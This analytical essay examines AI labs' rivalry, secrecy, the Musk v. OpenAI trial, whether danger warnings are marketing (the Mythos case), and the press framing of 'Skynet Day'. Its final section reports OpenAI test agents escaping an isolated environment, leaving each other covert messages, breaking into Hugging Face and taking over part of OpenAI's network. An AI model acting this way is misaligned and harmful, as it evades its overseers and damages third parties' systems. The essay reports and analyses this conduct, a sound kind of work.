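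But OpenAI was competing with Google before it had any investors. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, run through some sort of nonprofit. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Musk quoted both emails in his complaint to show that Altman had won him over with talk of safety, but they also show that both men wanted to beat Google.

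*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from OpenAI's nonprofit years, argued that OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind was itself harmful, because DeepMind would be more dangerous in a race with a credible competitor than it had been without one. If that is right, founding OpenAI may have intensified the race, even though it was set up as a charity to make that race safer.

The order of events also suggests that OpenAI's ambition led it to seek investors. OpenAI later wrote that it realised in 2017, while training a program to play the video game *Dota*, that it would need billions of dollars. In December 2018 Musk told the other founders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, writing, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Three months later OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. Investors therefore can't have started the race, though they may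 well keep it going, since a company that has spent billions of other people's money can't easily decide to stop.

*Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported testimony for Musk's side by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He said that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead, and that this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. A charity or a government would have much the same reason to hurry, so the threat he described doesn't depend on investors.

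Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the laboratories race mostly because they are afraid of each other, and that each chief executive is convinced he is the one who can be trusted with the technology. This is an essayist's interpretation of their motives, but Altman's email about Google fits it well.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Their statements are better evidence of competition across the industry than of anything peculiar to OpenAI, because Anthropic never went through OpenAI's change of structure. But Anthropic does have investors, so their statements don't rule out profit as a cause of the danger.

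Investors probably make a developer hurry more, particularly once it needs revenue to raise its next round. But OpenAI would still have faced competition from Google if it had found its billions elsewhere.

### Secrecy and outside checks

When a developer doesn't publish its research, other scientists can't check it for mistakes. Without a model's weights, they can't retrain it or examine its inner workings, but they can still test how it behaves if the developer lets them use it. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour. This was a real check on what the model could do, even though OpenAI kept the model's design secret, but it was limited because OpenAI chose the experts.

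Silence about problems is worse, because outsiders may not know there is anything to check. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's case, saying that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots and had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped that practice in 2024, after journalists exposed it. A developer can defend withholding model weights by arguing that publishing them would help criminals, but it is hard to think of a similar excuse for these agreements.

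Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind restricted what staff could say. Vishal Maini, who used to work there, told the nonprofit Palisade Research that when he joined, nobody at any level could talk publicly about the possibility of human extinction. Herbst, who quotes the interview, points out that Palisade is an advocacy group and was still looking for a sceptic willing to appear on camera. Maini's account is still useful because it describes a specific rule that former colleagues could confirm or deny.

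A developer with investors and secret weights can also choose to report its failures. Since July 2026, according to Herbst, Anthropic has disclosed cases in which its models reached real outside systems during security tests. In October it announced that its internal tests would have no live internet access until its monitoring could reliably detect such behaviour. Outsiders could then criticise these failures, but they had to rely on Anthropic to disclose them.

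Outside oversight may therefore be a better remedy for secrecy than publishing models. Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and goals was probably good for people now and in the future, and favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He was less sure about publishing code and science. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, also asked which parts of AI research should be open, and wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI. The worry about publishing and the fear of concentrated power are both reasonable, and a developer could address them by opening its safety records and decisions to inspection while keeping the weights private.

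### The 2016 email and the case against publishing

Less than a month after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is also blacked out emailed Musk and complained about the interviews in which OpenAI's founders praised open-source AI. The writer warned that sharing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. The email linked to *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), and Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders.

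The argument in Scott Alexander's essay depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, many people will have AIs of similar ability, and the main worry is who controls them. He thought OpenAI's plan to share its work made the most sense in that case. In a "hard takeoff", AI jumps from feeble to overwhelmingly powerful in a very short time. In his example, a toy AI as clever as a cow on 1 January has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

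Ilya Sutskever replied within an hour on 2 January 2016. He summarised the danger of OpenAI publishing everything. If a hard takeoff happens and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware can take the published work, skip the difficult safety part and build an unsafe AI first.

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk in an email that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". According to OpenAI (2024), Musk replied "Yup".

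OpenAI published this exchange to answer Musk's lawsuit, and it is strong evidence against the idea that investors caused the secrecy. More than three years before they had any investors, the founders were already planning to share less. But OpenAI's statement ended its quotation just before an awkward parenthesis, included in sdan's copy, in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

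That remark makes the founders' public promises look less idealistic. Bostrom explains that openness would help with hiring because the best young researchers like to publish to show other employers what they can do. The email therefore weakens the accusation that greed made OpenAI secretive, but supports the accusation that it misled people about how open it meant to be.

Bostrom added an argument that doesn't require a hard takeoff. Suppose a laboratory is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and a thorough safety test takes five months. It can run the test and still finish first. But if it has been publishing its methods and code, the rival may be only two months behind, and the laboratory would lose its lead by running the test. Openness can therefore make a race closer and discourage caution. Bostrom called his analysis preliminary, and he also saw a benefit in openness, which makes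 it harder for a small group to keep the rewards of AI to itself.

The adviser's 2018 email implied that a charity's open research could help a richer, profit-seeking company. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but went on publishing, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and use it at a much larger scale.

Whether secrecy makes AI more dangerous depends on the danger. Keeping weights private guards mainly against misuse. Before OpenAI published weights in 2025, it trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Private weights do little to prevent loss of control, and secrecy about tests and incidents makes that danger worse. The claim that secretly built AI is more dangerous is therefore fairly convincing when a developer hides a failed safety test, but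 often wrong when it keeps the model itself private.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he alleged that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft and was refining an AGI to maximise Microsoft's profits. His complaint relied on what he called the "Founding Agreement", excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman*. As he described it, OpenAI would be a nonprofit, its technology would be open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", and it would not keep anything secret for commercial reasons.

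Even on Musk's account, OpenAI was free to withhold a model it honestly thought was unsafe to publish. That would cover GPT-2, but not clearly GPT-4, for which OpenAI cited competition as well as safety. In its 2015 founding document, OpenAI made an even vaguer promise to open-source technology "for the public benefit when applicable".

Musk dropped the state case and filed a federal one in August 2024, with 15 claims, including fraud and racketeering. He called it a "tale of altruism versus greed". He listed dangers ranging from lost jobs, disinformation and impersonation to the manipulation of political and military systems and human extinction. He contrasted people like himself, who saw AGI as an existential threat, with Google and OpenAI, which he said saw "even greater profit and power".

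OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, alleging that he had "tried every tool available to harm OpenAI" and was only pretending to represent the public (OpenAI, 2025). In May, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of Musk's claims, including false advertising, and let others proceed.

The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", but Musk still told the jury that AI "could kill us all". Roytburg (2026) reported that he used *The Terminator* as his example of a bad outcome and *Star Trek* as a good one. When asked what a "Terminator outcome" was, he answered, "In the movie it's not a good situation."

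The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* describes how the judge eventually stopped Musk, saying, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case." When his lawyer insisted that the risk was real, she called it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks. She meant xAI, the for-profit AI developer he launched in 2023. Her remark is a fair reason to doubt Musk's motives, but it doesn't refute his argument.

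On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. It never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Daily Journal explains that OpenAI counted the three-year limit from 2019, when it set up the company. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the profit caps. That date is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own announcements, which put the end of the caps in 2025.

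Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims. Musk, who had sought $134 billion, wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it". The Decoder (2026) reported that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

A second trial is due in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027. Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Reuters. The case is about competition, so it is also unlikely to resolve whether OpenAI's structure makes its AI more dangerous.

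### Did the restructuring cause the Skynet comparisons?

If the for-profit company OpenAI created in March 2019 caused the Skynet comparisons, they should have become more common after that date and again when OpenAI loosened its structure further. If models and incidents cause the comparisons, they should follow events such as the launch of ChatGPT, and companies that never changed their structure should attract them too.

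| Date | Event | Change of structure? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Facebook changes the training of its bargaining bots | No | Stories that Facebook shut down bots with a private language |
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | No | "Too dangerous to release" |
| March to July 2019 | OpenAI announces its company, and Microsoft invests | Yes | Five articles about money and mission, none of which mentions Skynet |
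| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | No | Six times as many articles on AI, and a larger share with some element of danger |
| October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring | Yes | Headlines about becoming a for-profit |
| April 2026 | Musk testifies about the restructuring | No | Headlines about a "Terminator outcome" |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | No | "Skynet Day" |

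Particular models and incidents explain most of this coverage better than secrecy and profit do. Facebook fits the popular explanation especially poorly. It was a profit-seeking company throughout, so no change of structure could have prompted the stories, and they appeared even though it published much of its research. In American news, the share of AI articles that used the vocabulary of killer robots was also at its lowest in 2020, the year after OpenAI took on investors.

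The evidence is limited because the table's examples come from a small number of articles and there is still no monthly count to compare them with. The figures for ChatGPT are also hard to interpret because they cover the six months after its launch, which included Microsoft's $10 billion investment and the secretive release of GPT-4. Some of the extra alarm could therefore have been about OpenAI's behaviour, but much of the change that Ryazanov and colleagues found was about fraud and other misuse, which has little to do with who owns the company.

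The restructuring clearly led to *Terminator* headlines only once, in April 2026, and it did so indirectly. It gave Musk grounds for his lawsuit, and the lawsuit led him to talk about killer machines in front of reporters, an image he had already been using for years.

The trial also joined two accusations that the 2019 articles had kept apart, that AI could kill people and that its developer was greedy. The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026) paired the Terminator reference in its headline with the words "It could kill us all". Two paragraphs later, it reported Musk's complaint that Altman had put monetary gain ahead of OpenAI's mission. Together, the two accusations invite a comparison with Cyberdyne. The restructuring therefore seems to have helped critics cast OpenAI as the villain in a story they already knew, although the critic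 in this article was a competitor under oath and the reporter was quoting him.

A systematic count of articles could test this further. Spring 2019 would be a poor place to start, because OpenAI announced GPT-2 and its for-profit company so close together that either could explain a rise in frightening articles. OpenAI's restructuring announcements in May and October 2025 would be more useful, because researchers could compare coverage in the weeks after them with coverage in the weeks after a major model release that year.

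## Whether warnings of danger are a form of advertising

A company that warns people about its product also tells them that the product is powerful. Critics of the AI industry say this explains many of the industry's warnings. They argue that talk of danger attracts customers who want the most powerful tool and investors who want a share in it, and encourages rules that favor firms already big enough to comply. If they are right, much of the frightening coverage since 2019 has been free advertising for the companies.

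Within a day of the GPT-2 announcement, researchers were accusing OpenAI of using warnings of danger as publicity. Howard reported that many academics saw no reason for OpenAI to withhold the model except to get media attention. In 2024, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* extended the charge to the industry's optimists. Those who expect AI to save humanity and those who expect it to destroy humanity agree that it is enormously powerful, a view that Axios's technology editor, Scott Rosenberg, called self-serving for anyone who builds AI.

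Sam Altman made the most quotable version of this accusation in April 2026, against Anthropic. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared the company to someone who has built a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which had also held back a model. His comparison was also wrong about who was paying, at least at first, since $100 million was the value of the free use that Anthropic had promised to the organisations it gave access to.

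Critics can also advertise a company's technology without any planning by the company. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2021) welcomed most of the growing literature on technology's problems but objected to "criti-hype", criticism that repeats the seller's claims about a product but calls it bad instead of good. Musk's 2024 lawsuit is a good example, because it accused OpenAI of refining an AGI that nobody had shown the company possessed. A Skynet comparison can go further by implying that a chatbot is self-aware and controls weapons.

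### Three different accusations

People who call a warning "marketing" may mean any of these:

- The warning is insincere. The company doesn't believe it, or believes something much milder, and issues it for the publicity.
- The warning is sincere but convenient. The company believes it, but might have said less if saying it had hurt sales.
- The warning is accurate, and the press inflates it.

The last two can both be true of the same warning. The company may also be sincere but wrong.

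Most established outlets that discuss Anthropic's motives seem to favour the second version. Fortune (2026) described a long essay on AI's dangers by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as partly "a novella-length marketing message", but added that this didn't make him insincere. Anthropic's steps to prevent catastrophe also make its models more reliable and easier to control, which is what most businesses want. Amodei made much the same point in an earlier Fortune profile, where he spoke of "synergies" between safety work and selling to companies.

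### How Anthropic restricted Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test case so far, because Anthropic first withheld it and then sold something very similar two months later. The public learned of it by accident in March 2026, when a badly configured website exposed a draft post warning of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The danger the announcement described was misuse, and Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft,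 and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and that its eventual goal was for users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale" once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", but reporters shortened it to that, as they had in 2019. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic had made a model "it says is too dangerous to release to the general public". Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* put nearly the same words under its headline.

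The paraphrase is fairer than it was for GPT-2, because OpenAI had been tentative, whereas Anthropic wrote confidently that the fallout "could be severe". But it omits the second half of Anthropic's sentence, about selling such models later. A reader who never saw that half would naturally take the June release as a change of mind.

Both articles told readers about the accusation that such warnings are advertising. Platformer's author disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. He noted that ominous statements from AI companies can look like "a strange new form of marketing hype", so he asked outside experts. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told him that the project was "a big deal, and really necessary", and that in about six months freely downloadable models would be as good at finding bugs.

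The experts in Scientific American were calmer. Peter Swire of Georgia Tech called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors thought it was more of the same. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. Swire said this applies to security chiefs and the firms that sell to them as well as to AI companies. Stamos worked for a security firm, so his alarm deserves slight skepticism too.

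A Guardian article of 12 April, whose opening appears in AInauten News' *‘Too powerful for the public’* (2026), focused on the publicity and reported sceptics' view that the whole thing was "hype to lure investment". According to a summary in Claw Times, the article listed Anthropic's recent press, including a 10,000-word New Yorker profile and a Time cover, but did not claim that the company's fears were false.

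### How Anthropic released it

On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had "initially deemed" such models too dangerous. She added that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told her that the company was now more confident in its safeguards.

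These safeguards are filters that block requests about risky subjects in cybersecurity or biology and usually pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at least 95 per cent of sessions never triggered a filter. Only vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5, which is the safeguarded model with fewer filters.

Fortune's version suggests that Anthropic released what it had called too dangerous, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests that it had taken the dangerous part out. Bloomberg's headline is closer to what customers could do with the product on the first day, but it is a little too comforting, because the model still has the hacking ability behind its filters. Anyone who got past the filters would have something close to what Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic said that it had tested the filters extensively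 against such attempts.

Anthropic had said in April what would have to change, and by its own account that had changed, so the popular complaint that Mythos suddenly stopped being dangerous after two months is mostly wrong. A better complaint is that Anthropic alone decided when the filters were good enough, while it had an obvious reason to want a new product.

### The return of GPT-2

On 8 April, the day after the Mythos announcement, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News reposted Slate's 2019 article about GPT-2. In the thread, surprisetalk (2026), *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*, a commenter asked for a compilation of such moments and suggested several, including an early image generator that was supposedly too scary. The commenter added that they used OpenAI's coding tool and loved it. On 9 June, within hours of the Fable release, someone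 posted the GPT-2 story on the forum again.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that the industry oversells its systems, emphasized the parallel most. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" but credited Anthropic with "some admirable restraint". He quoted a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from fear used as marketing, and concluded that governments should decide what companies may release. His view had hardened by later in April, when he wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played".

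Marcus dropped the qualification after the June release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle" and that some of the people behind GPT-2 had been using the same routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." He named Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all left OpenAI for Anthropic. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the April announcement. He didn't show that the warning caused the rise, and a much better product might have had the same effect.

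Other people online went further and said that Dario Amodei had called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". OpenAI's post of February 2019 supports only part of that claim. It lists Amodei third among seven authors, so he did put his name to withholding the model and to the fear that people would misuse it. But Marcus is wrong to call it the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release" post, since that phrase came from the headlines. Amodei may have said it in an interview, but anyone who quotes him should cite that interview.

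OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but it was about to look for investors, so publicity would have been useful.

In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes Clark's later reflection on the episode, that someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of that class for about $20. Clark's reflections suggest an honest mistake about timing more than a publicity stunt, although a person defending his own past would probably say something similar even if it had been a stunt.

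### What the tests found

Arguments about motive can't show whether Mythos was dangerous. The fullest check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which the research group published two days after the Fable release. It splits Anthropic's claim into two, one about finding vulnerabilities and one about exploiting them. An attack requires both finding a weakness in a program and working out how to use it, for example to crash the program or run the attacker's own code.

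For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called equally good, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had been looking at results for an earlier and weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room to show a difference between them.

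That second problem affects an argument by the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He noted that Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known security test, compared with 66.6 for Anthropic's previous model, and called this solid incremental progress. One could also say that the failure rate had roughly halved. But the test appears to be CyberGym, which Epoch AI considers essentially saturated, so neither description is good evidence of the real difference between the models.

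Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI doubts that this increase reflects the new model's ability, because the organisations were suddenly spending far more on the search. If an old model finds ten vulnerabilities for every $1 million spent and the new one is no better, a company that raises its budget from $1 million to $3 million will still find three times as many.

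The most telling case is curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than those tools. Palo Alto Networks was much more impressed and reported a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it is a security company and a launch partner, and it was describing the newest models in general. The maintainer had less reason to praise the model, but curl is only one program and has been checked unusually well, so the result doesn't show how the model performs on ordinary software.

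Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Anthropic's most memorable examples, bugs that had survived for decades, therefore demonstrate the skill in which its progress is least certain. Epoch AI also concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that a wide release would probably force companies to patch software much faster.

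British government testers reached a compatible result. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in abilities that were already improving quickly. The model completed expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to Scientific American, and no model could do them before April 2025. But the simulated networks had hardly any defences, and Martin compared attacking them to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Tom Quinn, a reporter who covered the results, stressed that the institute couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

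Steady, predictable progress can still cross a dangerous threshold, but many commentators treated "it was expected" as a reason not to worry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made roughly this argument in *Claude Mythos #3*, writing that Mythos was on trend given its size and the time that had passed, but had crossed a threshold beyond which hacking ability was "quite scary". *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, likewise pointed to strong models throughout 2025 and still urged governments to treat Mythos as a national security risk. Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarmed explainer video days after the announcement, was less sure. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50.

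### Why a commercial interest doesn't settle it

An AI developer that warns of danger may benefit commercially from the warning and still be right. That interest is a reason to have someone else check the warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. The same applies to people who play the danger down, since Altman had a competing product and Marcus had a reputation as a sceptic.

The evidence that people at Anthropic mean what they say is fairly good. Amodei had left OpenAI over ethical concerns, according to Axios, and by early 2024 he put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, two years before Anthropic had Mythos to sell. Scientists with no model on the market say similar things. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent ten years at Google, warns that AI could control and obliterate people. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told Fortune in April that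 Mythos required urgent international cooperation. They could all be wrong, but a sales motive does not easily explain why they agree.

Anthropic's conduct also suggests that it believed its warning. It briefed senior US officials before the launch, and it gave the model to dozens of organisations and to British government testers, who could have embarrassed it by disputing the warning. That would have been a strange risk to take if Anthropic had known the warning was empty.

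The conclusion Anthropic draws from the danger is more suspicious than the warnings themselves. Amodei thinks that finding out how dangerous AI is requires building powerful systems, and Time's *Inside Anthropic* describes his hope that a careful company that competes well will start a "race to the top" on safety. Platformer called the underlying premise, that the people who want to protect everyone from dangerous models must build them first, "deeply uncomfortable". Someone can sincerely believe all of this, but these beliefs also justify running a large AI company, so anyone who wanted to run one would have a motive to hold them.

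### What would tell the three versions apart

| Version | What would support it | What is known about Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere | Internal messages in which staff call the model ordinary while the company warns about it | Anthropic let outsiders test the model, which counts against this |
| Sincere but convenient | The company publicises warnings that help sales and plays down those that would hurt them | The warning suited its brand, and general sale followed in two months |
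| Accurate but inflated | Outside tests bear out the company's own words but not the headlines | They do for exploits, but less clearly for finding flaws |

The claim about finding flaws still lacks a simple test, in which Mythos Preview and an older model would search the same previously unsearched software on the same budget, and researchers would count the real vulnerabilities and false alarms from each. If the older model did as well, Anthropic's announcement would have been too strong on that point, even if its staff believed it.

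Convenience is harder to test, because it concerns what the company would have done in other circumstances. The most useful evidence would be a warning that clearly cost the company money. If a rival were already selling an equally capable model and Anthropic still kept its own off the market, the marketing explanation would look weak. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) treats the government's June order to withdraw the new models as a case of the company's warnings being turned against it. The order certainly harmed Anthropic, but the company may not have foreseen it, so the order is poor evidence of why the company gave the warnings.

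The first version is unlikely on present evidence. The second and third together fit the Mythos case well, though Anthropic did some of the inflating itself when it treated the two skills as one.

### Crying wolf

Even an honest warning can do harm if the public has heard too many about dangers that didn't materialize. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, and people who remember that have some reason to take the next warning less seriously.

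A warning is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous when the developer issues warnings selectively. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. One developer warns about 9 of those 10 and about 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Half of its warnings are right, so each is worth taking seriously. Another developer warns about all 100, so only a tenth of its warnings are right, and readers learn nothing from them about which models are dangerous.

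The objection is therefore strong against general statements that AI might end the world when they accompany one product launch after another, but weaker against withholding a model, because companies seldom do that. Scientific American found no case between GPT-2 and Mythos in which a major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public. OpenAI's video generator Sora might count, since the company at first limited it to selected creators and testers. Even so, there were only a handful of cases in seven years. Anthropic did not withhold every model either, and put Opus models on general sale both before and after Mythos Preview.

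In the June discussion on Hacker News, one reader thought that caution had been reasonable in 2019, when nobody knew what fluent machine-written text would do, but was a gimmick by 2026. Another asked what message from a laboratory could ever count as genuine. Wording alone probably can't show that a warning is genuine. A test by someone who doesn't sell the model would help much more, and there was one in April. Scientific American reported both the 73 per cent figure and the missing defences, so its readers had some basis for judging the warning without having to trust Anthropic.

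## The July 2026 breach and the name "Skynet Day"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's computer systems during a test. Earlier arguments about dangerous models had mostly been about what people might do with them after release. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, and said it never intended to.

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each AI agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off filters that normally stop them from hacking. It ran them in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but some of them found a way out. They worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers, might hold material about the test, and broke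 into its servers to look for it.

### The break-in, by date

These dates come mainly from OpenAI's fuller account in August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

- Late May: A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, which it should not be able to do.
- 4 July: Heavy traffic from agents knocks out an internal service. OpenAI investigates, repairs the service and resumes its tests a few days later.
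- 8 July: Agents find a new way to leave each other messages.
- 11 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's servers.
- 13 July: Hugging Face shuts them out.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an "autonomous AI agent system" attacked it. It doesn't know whose, and has reported the attack to law enforcement.
- 19 July: A security alert leads OpenAI to agents that have meanwhile taken over part of its own research network. It starts to shut the tests down.
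- 20 July: OpenAI connects the agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and goes public the next day.

OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible a week after Hugging Face had shut them out and four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. It found no sign that they had tampered with the models and data it offers to the public. OpenAI later added that the intruders had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and used four accounts on other companies' services, but that OpenAI's own customers' data was not affected. The breach was serious, and the reported losses were data, credentials and a lot of staff time.

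Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. Those models' safety filters blocked the analysis because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the staff switched to a model with public weights that they could run themselves. The attacking models, by contrast, had been running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on openly shared models, so he would be inclined to think so, but the blocked analysis is a concrete example in his favour.

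### Where the name came from

The Associated Press published its "Skynet Day" story on 26 July, and Fortune republished it as *James Cameron tried to warn us*. In it, Kellman and Bahr (2026) called the phrase "the new shorthand for July 22, 2026" but didn't name anyone who had used it. The only member of the public they quoted on Skynet was a Reddit user joking about Lavender, an Israeli military program that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants. "Skynet Day" may well have been common online by then, but the story contains no evidence of it.

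The choice of 22 July as "Skynet Day" is also odd, because the break-in at Hugging Face was over by 13 July and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Many people read about it on 22 July.

Kellman and Bahr open their story with the line "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us" and write that Skynet now "looks more like a forecast". Further down, they write that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", and later that Skynet and its cyborgs "remain in the fictional realm". They also doubt that Cameron meant his film as a warning, which weakens their opening line. They end with his 2024 remark that the Skynet problem "is an actual thing". The disclaimers are clear, but they come between an alarming opening and an alarming ending, and, as Entman points out, readers notice most what comes near the top.

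The first paragraphs also conflate the models with the company that made them. Kellman and Bahr write that "OpenAI broke out of its test corral", but the models broke out of a test environment that OpenAI had built. A few lines later they describe the films as stories about people "looking to make money or build power" who push technology until it becomes self-aware. This part of the comparison concerns Cyberdyne, the films' reckless company, though they don't mention OpenAI's investors or its restructuring. The closest reference to either is a photograph, in the copy headed AP's *Skynet Day*, of Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, arriving at the Oakland courthouse in April during the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

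Other outlets then shortened the story, cutting the hedges first. ABC News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) has two in its headline, "for some" and "so-called". Fortune dropped both and put the subheading "'Skynet is coming' — well, sort of" directly above the sentence that says Skynet is not at hand. In Ohio, The Vindicator's full headline was *‘Skynet Day’* (2026). SecurityWeek, which writes for people who defend computer networks, used the line about a forecast as its summary.

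The wrong date also spread to the OECD's database of AI incidents. The database's AI-written entry, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), gives 22 July as the date the system escaped and hacked Hugging Face. The AP had named that day "Skynet Day" because of the day's headlines, not because the attack happened then.

### "Rogue", "lost control" and "accidental"

Reporters referred to science fiction before anyone wrote "Skynet Day". *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an AP story published by ABC News on 23 July, began by calling the hack a development "once seen only in science fiction". A day earlier, the German broadcaster DW had published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

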